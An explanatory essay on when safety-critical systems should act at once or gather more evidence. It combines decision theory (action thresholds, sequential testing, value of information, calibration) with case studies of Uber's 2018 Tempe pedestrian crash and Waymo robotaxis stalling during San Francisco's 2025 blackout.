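# Whether a system that never hesitates is safer than one that weighs its options

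## What waiting costs and what it buys

Anyone in charge of something dangerous, such as a surgeon, a fire officer or a computer driving a car, sometimes has to choose between acting on a sign of trouble at once and checking it first. Checking takes time, and the trouble may grow in the meantime. Acting at once saves that time but leaves no chance to catch a false alarm. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software was designed to delay emergency braking for one second to guard against false alarms. But a car that brakes hard for every false alarm, such as a plastic bag, will also eventually hurt someone.

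*Hesitation* is any delay between the moment a system could act and the moment it does, whether or not the delay is useful. *Deliberation* is time spent on more evidence or more computation before committing to an action. A system that hesitates without deliberating loses time and gains nothing. Deliberation has some benefit, but it is hard to know how much of it is worth the delay.

### Quick judgment, for and against

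The best-known case for acting without comparing options comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who began interviewing fire commanders in the 1980s. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), a fire chief warned Klein at the start of the first interview that it would be short, since he did not make decisions and just followed protocol. The project's findings partly support the chief. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 32 unusual incidents. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. They found signs that the officer had compared two options at fewer than 12% of those points. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

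Klein and his colleagues named what the officers did instead "recognition-primed" decision making. The officer recognises the scene as one of a familiar type, and the type brings a usual course of action with it. He runs that action through in his imagination. If it works there, he orders it; if it doesn't, he alters it or goes on to the next one that comes to mind. One officer reached a highway overpass to find a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a sign. He thought of the standard rescue harness, pictured his crew turning her over to fasten it, and dropped the idea as too dangerous. A second standard strap had the same fault. He tried to invent a new way of using the strap and found none simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, and sent for one. All this took under a minute. (The woman slipped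 through the belt, and a crew below caught her. Only afterwards did he see that a plain rope would have been better.)

The commanders did check their options, but one at a time, in their heads, and they stopped at the first that passed. The study is limited as evidence about safety. The researchers relied on officers' memories, sometimes years old, and counted an answer like "immediately" as less than a minute. They studied how officers decided rather than how well, and they mention errors of judgment in some of the incidents.

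The interviews clearly show that inspecting a fire first can delay fighting it. Fire officers use "size-up" for the inspection that in theory comes before any action. At one restaurant fire, the commander went down to a lower basement to size up the fire before ordering hoses, thinking it quicker to go without a crew. After finding the fire, he had to find his way back, climb several flights of stairs and lead the crew back down. At a factory, another commander saw flames coming through a wall, broke off his inspection and put the hoses on them at once.

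Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist known for his research on errors of judgment, assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army as a young man. He used field tests and an interview, and each time felt sure he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but his confidence did not weaken. He coined the phrase "illusion of validity" for this.

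Kahneman and Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* in 2009, after several years of trying to find out where they disagreed. Much of Kahneman's evidence concerns people who answer quickly and get it wrong. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, about half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard say ten cents, as do up to 90% at less selective universities. A few seconds of arithmetic would give them the right answer, five cents. Professionals also do badly in some fields. A review of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology, compared expert judgment with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and 65 showed no difference.

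"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" gives two conditions, agreed on by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, for trusting a quick judgment. First, there must be stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. Second, the person must have had long practice with fast, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though they could not at first explain how. Stock prices and long-range politics fail the first condition, so no amount of experience helps. Feedback can also mislead. The paper describes an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

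Experts can also face situations their experience doesn't cover. One incident in Klein's fire study was a blaze at an oil pumping station that took nearly a week to contain, and none of the local firefighters had the experience to handle it. Unable to rely on recognition, the officers slowed down and talked it over. They compared options deliberately at eight of the 22 decision points there, against ten of the 134 in all the other incidents.

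A fixed rule in a machine has to meet much the same conditions. Kahneman and Klein agree that rules outperform people where the cues are weak, because rules are consistent, and where the environment is so regular that people fail only through lapses of attention. But the designer needs a set of similar cases to build the rule from, and the environment must not change afterwards.

All of this helps us decide whose quick judgment to trust, but not how long to keep looking when the evidence is incomplete and time is short. That also depends on the losses from waiting and from being wrong.

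### The probability at which to act

A system that watches for danger can fail through a *false alarm*, which is acting against a danger that is not there, or a *miss*, which is acting too late or not at all against a real one. The *expected loss* of a choice is the average of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss. Acting brings the loss F if there is no danger, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. Holding back brings the loss M if there is danger, so its expected loss is pM. Acting is the better choice when (1 − p)F is less than pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and hence

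p > F / (F + M).

The ratio on the right is the *action threshold*. The derivation assumes that a correct decision causes no loss. If acting in time still does some damage, as when a hard stop saves a pedestrian but injures a passenger, M should be the extra loss from not acting, and the formula still holds.

Suppose a miss causes a loss of 100 and a false alarm a loss of 5. The threshold for acting is then 5/105, or 4.8%. A system that acts at a 5% probability of danger will be reacting to nothing about nineteen times in twenty, but on average it will still lose less than one that waits for a higher probability. If the two losses were swapped, the threshold would rise to about 95%. So frequent false alarms don't prove that a system is faulty, and neither does a failure to react to an alarming signal. Judging either system depends on the losses from a false alarm (F) and a miss (M), which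 people argue about far less often than the alarms.

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson used this reasoning in 1931, in an example about a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that require fine weather. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, his choice depends on the chance of fine weather, what he gains by going if it is fine, and what he loses by going if it rains.

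### When to stop looking

The threshold treats p as fixed. In practice a system can often improve its estimate of p by looking again, which takes time. The statistician Abraham Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes a way to manage this tradeoff. The investigator first decides what risks of a wrong choice are tolerable, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two courses of action. The number of observations isn't set in advance, so the test ends sooner when the evidence is clear than when it is muddled.

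In a simple model, a sensor reports either "danger" or "safe" and is right 80% of the time, whichever is true. The two possibilities start out equally likely, and the readings err independently of one another. The system acts as soon as one side leads by k readings. Only the lead matters, because a reading on one side cancels a reading on the other, so five readings against three leave the same odds as two against none. Each reading in the lead multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a lead of k gives odds of 4ᵏ to 1 and an error rate of e = 1/(1 + 4ᵏ). Each reading moves the lead towards the truth by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and the final lead towards the truth averages k(1 − 2e), so the system takes an average of k(1 − 2e)/0.6 readings before it acts.

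The table gives the results and the total expected loss when an error of either kind adds 100 to the loss and each reading adds 1, 5 or 10.

| Lead required (k) | Error rate | Average readings | Loss if a reading costs 1 | Loss if it costs 5 | Loss if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 35.3 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 6.4 | 25.8 | 50.0 |
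| 4 | 0.4% | 6.6 | 7.0 | 33.5 | 66.5 |

The best lead is three when each reading adds 1 to the loss, two when it adds 5, and one when it adds 10. The sensor and the stakes are the same in all three cases. At 10 a reading, a system that waits for a lead of three loses 50.0 on average, the same as a system that ignores the sensor and tosses a coin, which is wrong half the time. The careful system makes very few errors, but its readings add as much loss as its accuracy saves.

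Stopping when the evidence allows also takes fewer readings on average than fixing the number in advance. A system that always took five readings and followed the majority would err 5.8% of the time. A system that stops at a lead of two has almost exactly the same error rate but needs only 2.9 readings on average. More generally, Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that of all tests that are at least as reliable, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average.

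Some runs take much longer than average, which is a problem in emergencies. When the test requires a lead of two, it ends after two readings 68% of the time, but about 3% of runs are still undecided after six. Wald's test in its plain form has no *deadline*, a moment after which a decision can no longer change the outcome. A system that faces a deadline needs a *fallback action*, which it takes if it hasn't decided in time. The action threshold determines what that action should be. A run that is still undecided after an even number of readings is tied, so the probability of danger is 50%. If a miss counts as a loss of 100 and a false alarm as a loss of 5, that probability is far above the threshold, and the fallback should be to act.

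The example also assumes that the errors in the readings are independent. If a bent probe or a dirty lens skews them all in the same way, the tenth reading adds nothing to the first, but waiting for it does just as much harm.

### What another look is worth

The *value of information* is how much expected loss falls if a system gets one more piece of evidence before acting. In the sensor example, the expected loss is 50 with no reading and 20 with one, so the first reading is worth 30. The system should take that reading if doing so adds less than 30 to the expected loss.

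The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the expected value of looking at evidence before choosing is never negative, so long as the evidence is free. In the proof, as Skyrms sets it out in *The Value of Knowledge*, g(k, j) is the probability of result k multiplied by the expected benefit of act j given that result. Someone who chooses before looking must pick a single act for all results, so the most they can expect is the largest, over acts j, of the sum of g(k, j) over results k. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result, so they can expect the sum over results of the largest g(k, j). The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, since a person who has looked can still choose the act they would have chosen without looking. The two are equal when the same act is best whatever the result.

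This case of equality matters in emergencies. In the earlier example, a miss loses 100, a false alarm loses 5, and the odds of danger start out even, so acting at once has an expected loss of 2.5. One "safe" reading lowers the probability of danger to 20%, a second to 5.9%, and a third to 1.5%. Only the third brings it below the threshold of 4.8%, so a single reading cannot change what the system does and is worth nothing. The system could instead plan to take up to three readings, acting on the first that points to danger and standing down if all three are "safe". That plan takes 1.8 readings on average and reduces the expected loss from 2.5 to 1.6, so it is worthwhile only if each reading adds less than about 0.5 to the loss. Otherwise, the system should act at once. This is the strongest argument for a system that never hesitates, but it holds only where the losses are as lopsided as these.

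Skyrms lists the conditions of Good's theorem. Gathering the evidence must involve no loss of time or other resources. The person gathering it must be sure of learning from it in the proper way and then choosing the best act. And gathering it must not alter the thing in question. Skyrms illustrates the last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked whether he is sure it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. Emergencies tend to violate the first condition and often the last, since a fire spreads while the commander walks round the building. The theorem therefore doesn't always justify waiting, but it does show that any case against gathering evidence must rest on what would be lost by gathering it, or on showing that no result would change the act.

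### Calibration

The threshold and the stopping rule both use a probability to choose an action, so a wrong probability can lead to a wrong action. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often one is right. For example, nine in ten of the claims a calibrated forecaster makes with 90% confidence are true. *Overconfidence* is stated or implied confidence that is higher than how often one is right.

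Overconfidence in a sensor can make a system act too soon, even if its designers calculate correctly. Suppose they think the sensor is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%, and each reading adds 5 to the loss. They will calculate that the system should act on the first reading, with an error rate of 5% and an average loss of 10. In use, the error rate is 20% and the average loss is 25. If they had known the true figure, they would have made the system wait for a lead of two, and the average loss would have been 20.6. Designers can also underestimate the sensor. If they think it is right only 60% of the time, and each reading adds 1 to the loss, they will make the system wait for a lead of four, and the average loss will be 7.0 when it could have been 6.4. In this example, at least, underestimating the sensor increases the loss less than overestimating it does.

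Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, describes a penalty, due to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, that rewards honest confidence. A forecaster states a probability x for some event and is penalized (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time. The average penalty is 0.21 for a forecaster who says 70%, 0.27 for one who says 95%, and 0.30 for one who says 100%. Stating the true rate always gives the lowest average penalty.

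Without a discipline for checking their intuitions, people are poor at knowing when to trust them. Kahneman and Klein agree that a skilled intuition feels no different from an unskilled one. People's confidence depends largely on how consistent their information is, and much less on how good it is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make them very confident. However, Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer directly for their errors, seem to know better where their competence stops.

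Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful, since someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated. In the sensor example, a calibrated system reports 80% confidence at a lead of one and 98.5% at a lead of three. Each figure fits the evidence available at the time, and the extra readings justify the higher one.

### Why certainty is a separate fault

*Certainty* means treating a belief as having probability 1, or acting as if it had, so that no further evidence can change the action. Ordinary overconfidence differs because evidence can correct it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, multiplies the odds before a reading by a factor for how strongly the reading favours one side. For the 80% sensor the factor is 4. If a system starts with a probability of danger of one in a thousand, one "danger" reading raises it to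 0.4%, a second to 1.6% and a third to 6%, at which point a system with a threshold of 4.8% acts. A system that starts at exactly zero stays there however many readings it gets, because four times zero is zero.

The ordinary rules of probability allow a value of 1 for any statement. *Cromwell's rule*, named by the British statistician Dennis Lindley, is stricter. As Lindley's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2000) describes it, the rule reserves the value 1 for statements that follow logically from what one already knows. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken", quoted in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* approaches the same idea through log odds, a scale on which each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount. Probabilities of 0 and 1 lie infinitely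 far away on this scale, so no finite run of evidence can lead to them or away from them.

Following Cromwell's rule is not enough in an emergency. A system that puts the probability of danger at one in a billion satisfies the rule, because the probability isn't zero, but it would need fifteen "danger" readings in a row to reach even odds. If only four readings can arrive before the deadline, the system is effectively certain that there is no danger. How much doubt a system needs depends on how much evidence can still arrive.

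In Good's theorem, the value of a reading is calculated from the system's own probabilities. If the system gives danger a probability of 0, no result can change that, so the same act is best whatever the reading shows, and the reading has no value even if it takes no time or effort. A system that is wrongly certain there is no danger will therefore conclude, with no error in its arithmetic, that there is no point in looking. This can also happen in software that contains no probabilities. If it settles on one interpretation of its sensor data and stops consulting the sensor, it is certain in the same sense, whatever its designers believed about the sensor.

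### Fast and doubtful, slow and sure

Speed and certainty are separate, though a person who answers without a pause usually sounds sure. Speed is the time between the first sign and the act, while certainty depends on whether anything learned later could change the act. The students who say ten cents are both fast and sure. Kahneman and his fellow assessors were also sure, but they were slow. They ran field tests, held interviews and took their time over every candidate, and the school's statistics still could not weaken their conviction. More time would not have helped them, because they were not using it to gather evidence that could count against their conclusion.

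A system with a low action threshold can brake immediately at a 6% probability of danger, even though it still estimates that the road is about fifteen times as likely to be clear. If the next readings indicate that the road is safe, it releases the brake.

An officer in the fire study did something similar after leading his crew into a burning house. They sprayed what looked like the source of the fire at the back, but the water had less effect than it should have. He drew back and hit the fire again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He told the interviewers that he had no idea at that moment what was going on. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor they had been standing on fell into the basement, where the real fire was.

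## Driverless cars that paused in Tempe and San Francisco

The fire officer ordered his crew out of the burning house because the fire was not behaving as he expected. The software driving Uber's test car in Tempe encountered the same kind of mismatch several times in the seconds before the car hit a pedestrian, and each time it discarded its earlier observations and started again.

The crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, on a street with a 45 mph limit. A Volvo sport utility vehicle fitted with Uber's Advanced Technologies Group's own driving system was doing about 44 mph before it hit a 49-year-old woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's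 data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### How the software lost track of her

The car carried radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. The software used their readings to sort each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, based on the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

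| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
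| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It planned to steer around her to the right 1.5 seconds before impact, and 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could infer that goal from their movement, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians for long enough.

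Uncertainty about what she was need not have mattered much, because she was moving closer to the car's lane whether she looked like a vehicle or a bicycle. But the software acted on each label as if it were certain, and each change of label erased the record of her movement, the one kind of evidence that didn't depend on the label. In terms of the earlier sensor example, a system that resets the odds at every surprise can keep taking readings without ever building up a lead.

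After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the software to keep all of an object's earlier positions, regardless of how it was classified, and to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When they simulated the crash with the new version, it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to avoid her. Because the engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid, the simulation is better evidence about what caused this crash than about how the new software would handle others.

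### The second of action suppression

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity, or a jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s².

When the software recognised an emergency, it started what Uber called action suppression. It held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The concern was reasonable, since the driver behind is the person most likely to suffer from false braking. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had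 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although those figures don't show that false braking caused any of the collisions.

The one-second delay barely helped the operator, because the system did not alert her when it began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before it. She had been looking down for 34% of the roughly half-hour that the car had been moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and found that Uber's weak oversight of its operators had contributed. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn.

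If the car could still avoid the collision at the end of that second without exceeding its limits on braking and jerk, it would brake as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften a crash. So 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the software found that the collision was unavoidable, it sounded the alert and started to slow the car gently. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

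Under this rule, if Uber had removed only the pause, the alert would have come a second earlier but the braking would have been much the same, because the collision was already unavoidable within the system's limits when the pause began. The lost second would have affected the braking only if Uber had also let the car brake hard in a crash it could not avoid.

### What braking at once might have done

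The effect of those rules can be roughly estimated from the recorded speeds, though this estimate is not an NTSB finding. The car was doing 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) 1.2 seconds before impact, and it covered about 22 metres before it hit her.

If the car had started braking at that moment under its own limits, its deceleration would have risen by 5 m/s² each second, so it would have lost 2.5t² metres per second of speed after t seconds. It would have covered the 22 metres in about 1.22 seconds, slowed by 3.7 metres per second, and hit at about 35 mph. Without the jerk limit, it could have braked at 7 m/s² immediately and hit at about 18 mph (√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second).

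| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph (recorded) |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with Uber's later jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately, the police's figure for car and road | Stops just short |

The estimates assume a steady 43 mph at the start, but the car was already slowing gently for a right turn, which would take three or four mph off the 35 mph figure. No real brakes reach full force immediately, so the last two rows overstate how much the car could have slowed. Even so, the jerk limit made much more difference than the one-second pause. With the limit in place, braking a second earlier would have reduced the car's speed by only about 4 mph more.

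The car could have stopped completely within its own limits if it had started braking early enough. From about 44 mph it needed some 42 metres, 26 while the braking built up and 16 more at full force. It was that far from the woman about 2.2 seconds before the impact, a full second before the software recognised any emergency. At that point the software had classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. The one-second pause was a fault, but treating uncertain labels as settled for 4.4 seconds was a larger one, because the car could no longer stop within its limits by the time the pause began.

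The Uber car that hit a woman in Tempe also had Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, which could brake for pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. The NTSB reports that Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 of the 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

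Volvo's system would thus have braked only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The estimates above leave out much of the gain, because a braking car also arrives later, and she would have walked further by then. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed, so 17 out of 20 is probably too high. But the simulation suggests that a car that noticed her late could still have saved her if it had been free to brake hard.

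Uber later removed action suppression in steps and let the car brake hard to soften a crash. It also solved the radar problem and left Volvo's system running alongside its own. Uber told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. However, its cars were by then restricted to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where false alarms are rarer and less dangerous than on a 45 mph road.

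### Testing for braking at nothing

Any rule that makes cars brake sooner risks causing the false alarms that worried Uber. The US standard for automatic emergency braking on ordinary cars, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, therefore tests for both failure to brake and unnecessary braking.

Most of the tests check that the car brakes when it should. On a test track, it must warn its driver and then brake by itself to avoid hitting a stopped, slower or braking vehicle ahead, at up to 80 km/h (50 mph) without help and up to 100 km/h (62 mph) when the driver also brakes. It must also avoid dummies of adult and child pedestrians, in some tests with almost no light. The system has to respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 73 km/h (45 mph), just above the speed of the car in Tempe.

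Two tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives towards a steel trench plate, which road crews use to cover holes and which is safe to drive over. In the other, which 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* lists as the pass-through test, the car drives between two stationary vehicles outside its path. The car fails if automatic braking slows it by at least 0.25 g more than the driver's braking alone would, so the standard permits light braking when there is no hazard. The government's *Test Track Procedures for Heavy-Vehicle Forward Collision Warning* use similar scenes for trucks but are stricter, because even a warning counts as a false positive.

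Even if a car handles two known scenes correctly, we learn little about how often it will brake for nothing in years of ordinary driving. Truckers have told regulators about false braking set off by an overpass's shadow or a guardrail on a curve, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the US vehicle standards, has been investigating one make of truck since 2023 after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane.

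NHTSA adopted its automatic emergency braking standard for cars in May 2024, estimating that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year (National Law Review, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Carmakers challenged it in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal isn't final, so the 2029 date still stands. Tests of 2025 models show that current systems still have trouble at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency has also asked the public for data on false braking and its dangers. A safety group quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech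 in New Cars*, called the delay unnecessary and said it puts everyone on the road at further risk.

The action threshold depends on the losses from misses and from false alarms. NHTSA has published an estimate of the losses from misses but is still collecting evidence about false alarms.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. This caused a different problem for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California drivers must. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

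Sometimes, however, a car asks the company's remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. A staff member answers the question but doesn't drive the car, which waits for the answer. The answer usually comes promptly, but on 20 December so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars stood at dark intersections with their hazard lights on.

Waymo (2026) gave the numbers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the commission's rules count as stoppages, meaning the car could not go on without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the count overstates the trouble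 with the signals. The count also doesn't show how long the stops lasted beyond two minutes.

Signals were dark from about noon, but Waymo reported no notable trouble for the first several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose well above their usual volume, and at 5:55 the company suspended its service.

San Francisco's emergency, fire, police and transport departments counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the Saturday of a blackout, compared with six the Saturday before, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line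 for 53 minutes. The city warned that it could not cleanly separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout, and that its staff had been too busy to record everything.

At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck. His first messages got a thumbs-up in reply, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). At 8:24 she wrote that every location had been clear since before 7.

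### How a queue of requests builds up

Suppose cars send 25 requests a minute and the remote staff can answer 20. The backlog grows by 5 a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes.

These numbers are made up, but their scale is plausible. With 829 cars, 25 requests a minute means each car sends one about every 33 minutes. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. A proportional share for 829 cars would be about 19 agents, each answering roughly one request a minute.

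A queue like this can grow with little warning. If the cars send 19 requests a minute, the staff keep up and a car waits briefly at most. At 22 a minute, only 10% above capacity, 120 cars are waiting after an hour. That would explain several quiet hours followed by a rapid breakdown. The queue also remains for a while after requests fall. If requests in the example fell to 15 a minute after the first hour, the staff would need another hour to clear the 300 cars. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

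In a real queue, a car that is already waiting doesn't send a new request, which slows the queue's growth. But a stationary car also blocks the cars behind it, and they may then need help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking each other. He suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a company that handles such requests badly can cause delays that keep growing beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. The staff may have to free one particular car before they can free the rest, which is difficult if they treat every car as a separate case.

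In the days after the blackout, experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote staff. Smith also raised that possibility, and suggested that the staff's advice might instead have reached the cars in a form their software would not accept. Waymo, however, has attributed the delays to the backlog. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, had told Fortune (2025) that the fault seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

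In the previous section's examples, each extra reading added a fixed amount to the loss, but in San Francisco the delay from each check depended on how many other cars were requesting one. A single car that stops for ten seconds to confirm a dark traffic signal loses almost no time. If several hundred cars do the same in a blackout, each request lengthens the wait for all the others. An engineer who decides how cautious one car should be is therefore also deciding how many requests will arrive at once on the worst day, which is easy to miss. This fits Waymo's explanation that it had set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

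### The fixes, and what regulators learned

Waymo's staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. In the example above, cutting requests from 25 a minute to 19 would prevent the queue. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also sets off an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules.

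The city disagreed and asked the state to require every operator to have emergency plans scaled to the size of its fleet, and to test them in exercises with local agencies. It also wanted the number, length and location of stoppages, which companies report to the state in confidence. Smith has a more basic complaint about the term "minimal risk condition", which in the standard vocabulary of automated driving is what a car should reach when it can't continue. He has argued for years that the term needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not has arguably failed to reach that condition.

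At a conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative told the Public Utilities Commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company initially treated the number of stoppages as confidential and disclosed it three weeks later. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March. Officials heard that people had had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo would not say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would be able to respond faster.

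In February, Senator Ed Markey sent seven companies questions about their remote staff. His office says the questions covered how often staff step in and how long a signal takes to travel between them and the car. The answers showed that this delay varies by company, apparently because each one decides for itself how long a delay is safe (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Markey asked NHTSA to investigate. In an interview carried by Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the agency, had already argued for federal rules that would guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe.

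Stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked the state for standards covering both emergencies and large events. An update that helps cars recognise a blackout does not help when the traffic signals are working but the streets are full.

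### What stood behind each pause

Uber's car was overconfident, while Waymo's cars were underconfident. Uber's software assigned one label after another with high confidence, and each was wrong. Waymo's cars had a sound rule for dark signals and used it thousands of times, but at some intersections they waited for a confirmation that would usually have told them to go. In the earlier example, where each reading carried a fixed penalty, underestimating the sensor was the smaller error. In San Francisco the penalty for waiting grew by the minute, so unnecessary doubt did more harm.

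Both companies relied on people as a fallback. Uber's car continued at nearly full speed while its operator failed to act, whereas Waymo's cars stood still until remote staff answered. Both arrangements worked on ordinary days, which were a poor test of them. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Long, uneventful supervision tends to make people stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. In San Francisco, the blackout that left the cars needing help also overloaded the remote staff who were supposed to provide it.

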